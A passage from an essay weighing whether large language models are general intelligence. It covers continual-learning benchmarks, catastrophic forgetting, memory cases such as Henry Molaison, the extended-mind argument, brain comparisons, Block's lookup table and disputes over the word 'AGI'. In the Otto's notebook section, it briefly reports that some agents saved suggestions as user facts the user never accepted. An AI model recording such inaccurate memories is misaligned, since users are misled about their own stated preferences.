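The zero is partly due to a rule that testers must turn off external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching stored text as a workaround that hides the missing ability, and suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Their score is a fair description of the network but a poor one of GPT-5 as people used it in ChatGPT, which already had saved notes.

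### Learning on the job

Remembering a delivery charge is a modest kind of learning. The objection would be more serious if agents also failed to improve at their work, since nearly every new employee improves.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this in six areas, including poker, sales forecasting and software engineering. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables change their names and some columns change their format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers also ran each system without any memory of earlier questions, and compared the two results:

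gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has gained 20 of a possible 80 points, so its gain is 25%. The best system, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4% with no special memory, only the whole transcript in its context window. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full transcript and 7.8% with a notepad, although it did as well with an automatic memory system called Mem0 as with the transcript. Systems often stuck to an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

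These gains are real learning, but the best of them happened inside the context window, which Agüera y Arcas himself regards as short-term memory. Each task also had only tens of problems, far fewer than a person would face in a year on the job.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and another started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline their lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

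Experience made the agents faster but hardly improved their final work. We would still call that learning in a person, but it may be a fairly shallow kind, because the experienced copies could reuse code as well as ideas. The researchers also ran each comparison only once for four of the five agents.

*Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent helps a team that uses an old design for a computer processor. It first finds out which bug fixes affect the team's chips. In later levels, it adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 28 of the 120 tasks.

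This is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist has about 27 items. If an agent had a 98% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass only

0.98²⁷ ≈ 58%

of the levels. Of the levels it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% at the first stage, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. It didn't steadily improve, but later levels have longer checklists, so the extra difficulty could be hiding some learning. To find out, testers would have to compare it with a copy that lost its memory after every task, and the exam doesn't include that comparison yet.

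Scores on the exam depend a lot on the software around the model. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in a system called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. None of the three experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current systems may do better.

### Changing the weights during use

All three experiments kept the models' weights fixed. A system that updated its weights from experience as it worked would answer the objection more directly.

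The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a digit, and it lost that skill as they taught it to add two.

This happens because the same weights serve more than one purpose. Imagine a tiny network with two weights, a and b, and two inputs, x and y:

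output = a × x + b × y

A small network that outputs ax + by has learned to output 2 when x and y are both 1, using a = 1 and b = 1. A trainer now wants it to output 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Since y is 0, b doesn't affect the new answer, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the old one is now 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone leaves b at 1.

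Engineers have several partial remedies. They can mix old examples with the new ones, which would work in the tiny network. They can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or freeze the original weights and train a small extra set. The last method would suit the caterer, because a provider could keep a separate extra set for each customer.

Test-time training adapts a model's weights, or a trainable memory attached to the model, using the material it processes during use. This counts as long-term learning only if the changes last beyond the session. *RPMem* (2026) describes a way to store information about a user in learned numbers and carry it from one session to the next. The researchers tested the method with five language models on questions that depended on earlier sessions. Depending on the model, it scored about 6 to 20 percentage points higher than the better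 of giving the model no history and giving it the full history.

This is promising for preferences and corrections like the caterer's, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a trade this way. Written notes also have a practical advantage over learned numbers, because the caterer can read them and delete any that are wrong.

### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison is a famous apparent counterexample to the first premise. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. The operation destroyed much of his hippocampus, which turned out to be essential for forming new memories of events. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, could hold a conversation but would soon forget it. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953, but his IQ was 112, slightly higher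 than before the operation.

An LLM without saved notes is somewhat like Molaison, who once kept the number 584 in mind for about 15 minutes by continually working at it, then lost it when he turned to something else. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, another severe memory disorder, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. If he is right, general intelligence doesn't require the ability to form new memories of events.

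Molaison had been learning normally for 27 years, but an LLM has also learned a great deal before anyone uses it, so this doesn't obviously separate the two. People also don't need decades of normal memory to develop general intelligence. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one by age four and one at age nine. They had very poor memory for everyday events, yet they went to ordinary schools and reached low-average to average levels in language, literacy and factual knowledge.

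A better reply is that none of these people had stopped learning. Milner had Molaison trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Molaison improved greatly over three days, although he didn't remember doing it before. He could also draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation. The three young people learned to read and picked up thousands of facts. A model with fixed weights can't do any of this unless something outside the model keeps the information.

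Molaison's IQ is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an IQ test takes an hour or two and mostly measures what a person can do in that time. He scored 67 on a separate memory test, where the average is 100.

A more defensible premise is that general intelligence requires some form of lasting learning, though not necessarily memory of events. Even then, a mind need not meet this requirement at every moment. Suppose a teacher took a drug that stopped all lasting learning for an afternoon. She could still explain fractions, and nobody would say she lacked general intelligence during that time.

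The premise is more convincing as a claim about what someone can achieve over months. Molaison's job at a rehabilitation centre was mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and after six months he couldn't describe the work. Most people would say he had general intelligence with a serious impairment, but he couldn't have replaced the manager of a mine, which is the sort of replacement Gubrud's definition of AGI requires.

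### Otto's notebook

The second premise depends partly on whether saved notes count as a system's own memory. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, and that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

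They limit this claim to records like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, can consult easily and automatically trusts. They also suggest, less confidently, that he needs to have consciously accepted the information at some point.

An assistant's notes partly meet these conditions. The software can make them available in every session, but the model may not act on them, and the agents in the pilot study often didn't. Hermes and OpenJarvis also recorded suggestions as facts when the user had never accepted them. If Otto regularly read the right address and walked somewhere else, his notebook would be a poor substitute for memory. But better software and better models could fix these problems, so the argument gives no reason to exclude notes in principle.

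Hendrycks and colleagues exclude external tools, much as a psychologist wouldn't allow a notebook in a memory test. This makes sense for testing what the model can do by itself, but less for judging a product, since a caterer who uses it to prepare a price quote only cares whether the quote is right. Still, someone who counts the model's external notes as memory should say that the LLM together with its software is general, which is a slightly different claim from the one Agüera y Arcas makes.

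Even a perfect notebook is much better for recording an address than a skill like riding a bicycle. Agents can save more than Otto could, including working programs, and the language models that controlled a simulated humanoid used notes and code to keep what they had learned from practice. But a model can't save a skill this way if it can't express the skill in words or code. Molaison had almost the opposite problem, because he kept his new skill at mirror drawing but couldn't remember acquiring it.

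### Fixed skills and new problems

Agüera y Arcas rejects the first premise. He told the Hindustan Times that the lack of durable memory doesn't negate generality. In his interview with the Poggio Lab, he mentioned things "we haven't yet engineered correctly" and things about brains that would help the models if researchers understood them. This suggests that he sees memory as an improvement to a system that is already general. His comparison with ENIAC supports his position, because ENIAC was a general-purpose computer even though its operators originally had to reset its cables and switches for each new problem.

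The best case against him is that a stock of fixed skills, however large, is not general intelligence. We usually assume that someone who can play Go or run a shop can adapt when her opponents or customers change. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a trick that another computer program had helped to find. A strong human player would have seen through it after a few defeats. The Go program's weights didn't change between games, so it kept losing in the same way. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills supports this view, because we could know every skill a system has without knowing how well it could learn another.

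This describes the Go program better than it describes an LLM. A user can explain a trick to an LLM in a sentence, and it may avoid the trick for the rest of the session. GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed. LLMs do acquire new skills, but they lose most of them when the session ends. A student who learns algebra this year can use it to learn calculus next year, whereas a model that works out something difficult today starts tomorrow with the same weights, plus whatever the software has saved.

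The founders of the field set two different standards for learning. The preface to the 2007 book requires only that an AGI can learn to solve new kinds of problem. LLMs can do this through in-context learning, so by that standard their lack of long-term memory doesn't count against them. The opening chapter also requires a system to improve with experience, which today's agents do only to a limited extent. They gain some skill over tens of related problems and often reach a good answer sooner, but their final answers are not reliably better. An agent that kept getting better at a job for months, without its developers retraining it, would meet the chapter's standard too, whether it stored what it learned in its weights or in notes.

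## The objection that the models are not built like brains

Some critics would deny that LLMs have general intelligence even if they had reliable long-term memory, because the models work so differently from brains. Agüera y Arcas accepts that the differences are large. He told the Poggio Lab that the strengths and weaknesses of people and models don't match up, "like two different keys." But he doesn't think an unfamiliar design makes a system less intelligent.

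### How an LLM differs from a brain

A brain learns while it works, by strengthening and weakening the connections between its cells. Developers train an LLM first and fix its weights before putting it to use, which is why it has trouble forming lasting memories.

Signals also travel differently. To choose a token, an LLM passes numbers through its layers in one direction, from first to last. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, many connections run backwards. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, an online chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, describes feedback as the dominant kind of connection in both the sensory and motor areas. When someone searches a field for red flowers, feedback can prepare the visual areas to pick out red.

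An LLM does have a loop, but it runs outside the layers. Each token the model produces is added to the context window and becomes part of the input for the next one. Agüera y Arcas calls this "recurrence without recurrence". He doesn't think internal feedback could compute anything that a model with a big enough window couldn't, though he finds it "crazy wasteful" to reread so much text for every token. His interviewer, John Gabrieli Buchet, replied that two designs can be equivalent in theory and still differ in what they can learn in practice. The model also has no internal activity between steps, and so no sense of time. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives the example of asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, which it can't do without running a separate program.

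One difference, the lack of an inner monologue, has largely disappeared. In 2024 Agüera y Arcas counted it as a real gap, since a chatbot could think only by starting to write its answer. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning, which the user doesn't see, before they answer.

The units of an artificial neural network are much simpler than brain cells. A unit combines its weighted inputs and outputs a number. A real neuron fires, sending a sharp pulse of electricity down a long fibre, and the pattern of these pulses can carry information. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires more the further the maggot's body stretches. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. A human brain also has some 100 trillion connections, runs on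 about 20 watts, and uses slower chemical signals that change how whole regions behave.

An LLM also has no body. It has never picked up a cup, and what it has learned about cups comes from text and pictures that people made.

Finally, a large language model needs far more language than a child does. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, which a child would need well over a million years to hear.

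Chen and colleagues, in a passage quoted at Daily Nous, answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. This is true of skills a model already has, but it is less reassuring for subjects on which people have written very little, where a slow learner may never catch up. In-context learning partly makes up for this.

Word counts also exaggerate the gap. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have from text. But children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the whole explanation. Evolution probably gives children a head start. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that newborns already recognise faces, whereas a network's weights usually start out random.

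Models can also learn more from well-chosen text than from random text. Antikythera's *Generality*, another chapter of the book, describes a 2023 Microsoft experiment in which models with only ten million weights learned to follow and reason about simple stories in language that a three- or four-year-old would understand. A large model had written the stories, so the small models benefited indirectly from its enormous training.

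### Prescriptive and empirical criticism

In their *Noema* essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive criticism from empirical criticism. A prescriptive critic says that a system must have a certain design to count as AGI, however well it does in tests. An empirical critic says that the system's design won't work, or that another would work better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism because they think a good test should be enough, and that an inadequate test should be improved. They consider empirical criticism useful for research, but think that passing the test refutes it.

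The earliest known definition of AGI, which Gubrud gave in 1997, does not require a brain-like design, so it does not support critics who treat such a design as a requirement. But most well-known critics make claims that are at least partly empirical.

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs "the machinery of symbol manipulation", by which he means explicit rules that apply to anything of the right kind, as in algebra. Someone who understands that x + 0 = x can apply it to a number she has never seen, while a network that has only learned statistical patterns might not. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that networks can learn symbolic representations by themselves, and can in theory approximate any function that a computer can compute. The theory guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

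Results have weakened Marcus's position more than the theory did. LLMs now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which takes long chains of strict logic. But they often use proof checkers, or write and run programs, and these tools work by manipulating symbols. Marcus counts such combinations as support for his view, with some justification. The evidence is against the idea that a network can't reason unless engineers build symbols into it, but it fits his advice to give networks symbolic tools.

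The linguist Noam Chomsky's objection is harder to classify because only part of it can be tested. In a 2023 New York Times essay, he and two co-authors wrote that LLMs differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language, and that this leaves them with "ineradicable defects". A system that passed every test could still differ from people in this way, but calling the defects ineradicable is a prediction that the models will keep failing at something. Chomsky and his co-authors also claimed that such models could learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on ordinary English and on altered versions with unnatural rules, such as putting a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which counts against the claim, although they were tiny by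 current standards and made some progress with the unnatural rules. Chomsky is mainly interested in how children acquire language, which no test score could settle.

LeCun's criticism is almost entirely empirical. He thinks an intelligent system needs a good world model, an internal model of how things work that lets it predict the results of its actions. He also thinks training on text won't produce one. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text contains that information. Within two years, ordinary chatbots were answering this correctly.

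LeCun also argued that errors must build up as a model writes. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course, and the model never recovers. The chance that a 500-token answer stays on course is then

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Models now write correct proofs many times that long. They can notice a mistake and go back to correct it, so the assumption that they never recover from one is wrong.

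It is still unclear how good their world models are. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second network that could work out the position of the pieces from the transformer's internal activity, which suggests that the transformer had kept track of the board without ever seeing one. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel doubts that this tells us much about models of the physical world, because a list of Othello moves determines the position but no description of a kitchen covers everything in it. He also cites evidence that the transformer relied on rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as "B4 is empty if nobody played there before A4".

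Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that anyone who denies LLMs have world models is "just in denial", and that the real question is how well those world models generalise. Like the critics, he had once assumed that general intelligence would need some special structure, or "pixie dust", but he says the transformer contains none.

Borrowing features of the brain may still improve AI. Quanta Magazine reports preliminary work by Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University, in which networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. This is a reason to try other designs, but it doesn't show that present models aren't general.

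### Block's look-up table

If passing a good test is always enough, it shouldn't matter how a machine passes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a counterexample, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. Its programmers have written all the replies in advance. Each time the person types something, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and sends the reply stored for it.

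This machine would do as well as its programmers in any typed test of an hour or less, but it only looks up stored replies. Better questions wouldn't expose it, because the programmers could store replies to those too. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. It is hard to see how its language could reveal this during the test, when its replies are by assumption as good as a person's, although it would have no stored replies once the hour was over.

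An LLM can't be a table of this kind, because the table would be far too large. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible exchanges of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these exchanges are gibberish, so a real table could leave them out. But even if only two tokens made sense at each point, about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) exchanges would remain. A model with ten trillion weights has only 10¹³ numbers, far too few to store each exchange separately.

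In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) estimated that a table as big as the known universe would cover less than a minute of conversation. He wanted to reconcile Block's argument with the strong intuition that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. Since nobody could build the table, a machine of realistic size that passes a long enough test must be doing something else, and Shieber took that as good evidence of intelligence.

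A model that replies sensibly to far more exchanges than it could store has to compress, producing its replies from a much smaller set of general procedures. Better predictions also make for smaller files, because the penalty that training reduces, −log P, is (with logarithms to base 2) about the number of bits that a standard coding method needs to store the token. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's test, and proposed using compression to measure progress in AI.

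Compression doesn't guarantee intelligence. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, could reply to any of the 10⁴⁷⁰ exchanges using a short list of rules, because its replies were vague enough to fit almost anything. An LLM's replies are specific and often correct, which is much harder to achieve with a few crude rules. Some of its procedures may still be narrower than they look. Agüera y Arcas's example of multiplying three-digit numbers is fairly weak because there are only 810,000 pairs, and a large model could memorise all the answers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that multiplied them reliably would have to use a method.

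Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. But behaviour combined with a limit on the system's size does give some insight, because the limit rules out a lookup table.

Tim Maudlin answers, in the discussion at Daily Nous, that the size of the table doesn't matter. Block needed to show only that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, and he did. That leaves open how large such a system must be. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove such a system can be smaller than the visible universe.

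Maudlin is right that intelligence isn't defined as behaviour alone, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig trust tests too much as a general principle. But he can't use LLMs as examples of unintelligent systems with good output unless we already know that they are unintelligent. A lookup table is usually called unintelligent because people worked out all its replies beforehand, so the intelligence is theirs, as Maudlin says. That reason doesn't apply to an LLM answering a new question, because nobody worked out its answer in advance.

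Maudlin also thinks a system's origin is legitimate evidence about whether it is intelligent. A computer didn't grow up or go to school. He would more readily believe that a silicon-based alien was intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Maudlin is using what we know about a system to decide how to interpret its success. His objection doesn't fit Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's distinction, because he doesn't insist on a particular design or predict that the models will fail a test.

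Developers train LLMs on an enormous amount of text by intelligent people, so a model could seem intelligent by staying close to what those people wrote. This is a reason to be cautious about calling LLMs intelligent, but the suspicion becomes less plausible when a model solves a problem whose solution nobody had written down.

### Bodies and robots

Spiegel thinks a truly general system must be able to solve problems in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. He writes that people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way.

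Chen and colleagues consider it an anthropocentric bias to say that intelligence requires a body. They say that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Commenters at Daily Nous objected to both examples. Will Conner said that people who require a body usually mean that a general intelligence must get feedback from its environment and adapt to it, not that it needs a human body. He also argued that the alien example shows intelligence rather than *general* intelligence, and that Hawking was nothing like a brain in a vat because he had a body and made his own decisions. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do. If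 controlling one's movements is one of those tasks, the alien could be extremely intelligent and still not meet their definition.

Story objects to the wording of the definition, which could be fixed by leaving out motor control. Conner's objection is harder to answer. Hawking moved normally until his early twenties, so his life shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement. It doesn't show that anyone could develop it without a body, and an imaginary alien can't show that either. However, LLM agents do get some feedback. When a program they run crashes, they read the error message and try something else. Whether a system can become generally intelligent from text and this sort of feedback is an empirical question.

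In *Generality*, Agüera y Arcas argues that text is as real a signal as light or sound, and it does contain a lot of second-hand information about the senses. He describes a 2023 study in which researchers asked language models how similar pairs of colours, tastes, sounds and other sensations were. The models were given only names or numbers, such as "quinine" or a pitch in hertz. Their judgements generally agreed well with people's, and larger models did better. But text contains less information about physical skills, such as how tightly to hold an egg, because people seldom write them down. Agüera y Arcas accepted in the Poggio Lab interview that a model would understand three-dimensional space better if it also trained on video, and that one that could crawl around like a baby would need much less exposure.

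Engineers have begun to give these models bodies. Waymo's driverless taxis, which use large transformers, were already carrying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix in 2024. They are specialised for driving, so the general-purpose language models that controlled a simulated humanoid in 2026 are better evidence about generality. Their performance refutes the strong claim that a language model can't control a body, but even the best of them failed four times in ten, which is too often for a job such as cleaning.

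### Prediction and brain recordings

Prediction may also be an important similarity between brains and LLMs. According to the predictive-brain hypothesis, brains evolved to keep predicting what will happen next, including the effects of the animal's own actions. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika give the example of reaching for a cup of water, during which the nervous system continually compares its predictions with signals from the eyes and hand and corrects the errors. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that the success of LLMs was "a very powerful vindication" of the hypothesis.

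This seems too strong. LLMs show that a large network can acquire many human abilities by learning to predict, but not that people acquire them in the same way. To borrow Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's comparison with wings, nobody could discover how birds fly just from knowing that planes do. The amount of text LLMs need is also a reason to suspect that children do more than predict the next word.

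Recordings of brain activity are more direct evidence. In a typical experiment, researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen to sentences, then give the same sentences to a language model. They fit a formula that predicts the recorded activity from the model's internal activity and test it on new sentences. Quanta Magazine reports that Ev Fedorenko's team at MIT found similarities in how artificial networks and the human brain process sentences. In a 2024 preprint, the team also found that different networks develop activity similar to each other's and to the brain's.

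Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* describes a later study by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and Georgia Tech, who re-examined the strong correlations between language models and the brain's language network. They compared models at different stages of training and found that the resemblance increased mainly as the models learned the rules of language. It had less to do with the models' knowledge of the world and their reasoning, which went on improving. The resemblance is therefore better evidence that models handle sentences somewhat as people do than that they think as people do.

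A correlation doesn't require a common mechanism, either. A mercury thermometer and a digital one give nearly the same readings because they respond to the same weather. In the brain studies, the model and the person respond to the same sentences. Some of the model's operations would also be hard to do with neurons. The Transmitter gives the example of transformers multiplying two sets of activity together to calculate how strongly words are related, but Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that some brain structures might do something similar.

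A poor match between a model and a brain is hard to interpret too. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Aran Nayebi pointed out that brains vary, so a mismatch may reflect differences between brains rather than a fault in the model. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that comparing two systems that are both so hard to see inside is like "the myopic leading the myopic."

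## Whether the disagreement is about facts or about a word

Legg and Agüera y Arcas both think LLMs are not narrow, and both accept that the models do some ordinary things worse than people. They disagree about whether to call the models AGI. This disagreement may be only about what "AGI" means, and philosophers have a way to check whether it is.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, begins with a story from William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel keeps its front towards him. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

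Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of a word. To test for this, he bans the word and asks both sides to state something they still disagree about. The new statement has to be part of the original dispute, meaning that if the two sides came to agree on whether it was true, they should also agree about the original question. If they can't find such a statement, the dispute is almost certainly verbal. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another, so we have to apply the test to particular people.

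### Banning the word "AGI"

The dispute between Agüera y Arcas and Legg is mostly about what "AGI" means. They could replace the word with two terms. A system is AGI-1 if its competence isn't confined to a fixed set of tasks, and AGI-2 if it can do the mental tasks that people typically can. Legg seems to accept that LLMs are AGI-1. Agüera y Arcas grants that models have failed at problems most people find easy, so he could accept that LLMs are not yet AGI-2.

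Voss refuses to call LLMs AGI because their core models can't learn in real time. Agüera y Arcas agrees that a model's weights don't store what it learns in a session, but he doesn't think generality requires durable memory. Suppose they considered the statement "today's LLM agents keep getting better at a job for months". If they agreed it was true, Voss might accept that AGI had arrived. If they agreed it was false, Agüera y Arcas still wouldn't change his mind. The statement therefore fails Chalmers's test, and this dispute also seems to be about what the word requires. They may well disagree about whether present methods will ever produce durable learning, which is an important factual question, but they could settle it without agreeing on whether AGI exists today.

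The dispute between Chen and colleagues and their critics Quattrociocchi and colleagues is largely about facts. If everyone agreed that the models' success on tests carries over to unfamiliar tasks about as well as a person's does, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would lose their main objection, which is that success on benchmarks doesn't show robust competence. If everyone agreed that it doesn't, Chen and colleagues would have to give up their claim, because they argue that general intelligence is the best explanation of how the models behave.

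Without the word "AGI", people can still disagree about these questions:

- Will present methods, with more engineering, produce systems that keep learning for months?
- How well does a model's success on familiar tasks predict its success on new ones?
- Can a model tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong?
- How much physical skill can a system learn without a body?
- Does a model understand or feel anything?

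If we apply the test again and ban "understand" as well, part of the question about understanding and feeling becomes a question about what the model can do. "Feel" is harder to replace. Chalmers allows an exception for words that express very basic ideas, since banning them may leave people unable to state a real disagreement. "Conscious" could be one of those words.

With other questions, there is nothing left to discover once people agree about what each system could do. One is which of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Astra was the first AGI. Another is whether a zero for long-term memory disqualifies a system that does well at everything else.

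The test also separates Agüera y Arcas's two arguments. His thought experiment about the year 2000 is openly about a word. Even if everybody at the time would have called Gemini AGI, we would learn only what they meant by "AGI", and nothing new about Gemini. His training argument begins with a factual claim, that learning from broad data lets a model attempt tasks its designers never chose. Its last step, that whatever isn't narrow is general, is about the word.

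### Are people general?

Some researchers would rather drop the term AGI than define it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and we rarely notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but software beats him easily, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, a definition of AGI modelled on people isn't really about generality.

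They also argue that no system could be good at everything, and cite the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Whatever the first two digits are, one possible string ends in 0 and another in 1, so every rule for guessing gets exactly four of the eight possible strings right. A rule can do better only if some strings are more common than others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a specialist will usually beat a system that spreads its resources over many tasks, and that we shouldn't expect the best AI for predicting protein structures to also fold laundry.

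They propose a different aim, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis considers brains general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

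That is true, but few people who call an intelligence "general" mean that it can solve every possible problem. Goertzel and Pennachin said in 2007 that human intelligence isn't all that general, and still found the word useful for distinguishing a person from Deep Blue. Carlsen loses to computers at chess, but that doesn't make his range narrow, since he could also learn to drive or run a shop. The theorem isn't much of an obstacle either, because real problems aren't a random sample of all possible ones. They share patterns, and a system that learns those patterns can do well at many of them.

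The new aim also depends on generality. A system that can learn anything people can do must have at least the range of a person, whatever we call it. Measuring how fast it learns also requires choosing which tasks to test. GPT-6 Astra already learns faster than most people on one such set of tasks, the games of ARC-AGI-3. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that predicting tokens is the best way to build an adaptable system, and prefer models that predict a compact summary of what will happen next. They share Agüera y Arcas's enthusiasm for training without labels, so if both sides stopped using the word "AGI", they would still have a fairly specific factual disagreement about what such training should predict.

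### Is AGI a good goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, deliberately offer no definition of AGI. They argue that it is a bad main goal for the field, whatever it means, because talk of AGI makes six problems worse:

- People who share a word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to bad experiments, because almost any result can seem to support a claim that nobody has stated precisely.
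- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals they pursue.
- Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people and academic disciplines that AI affects have little say in its aims.

One paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on data the model didn't see in training. It recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them and involve more people in choosing them.

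They consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. They accept that this may help, but think the word's associations would still encourage hype. They also think AGI appeals because it offers one unifying goal, which conflicts with their call for many goals.

This is good advice for planning research, but someone can accept all of it and still ask whether LLMs are general. A person may think the United States should have spent the Moon landing money on something else without doubting that the astronauts got there. There is also a case for generality as a goal, because a system that can attempt unplanned tasks may help people whose needs no developer would have anticipated. Somebody still has to check that it works for them.

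### Does "general intelligence" mean anything?

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. The best reply is Goertzel's view that no real intelligence is totally general but one can be more general than another. GPT-3 could do many more kinds of task than a network that reads digits, and that comparison makes sense even if nobody can say what complete generality would be. Such comparisons are less clear when each system can do things the other can't, because the answer then depends on which tasks matter more.

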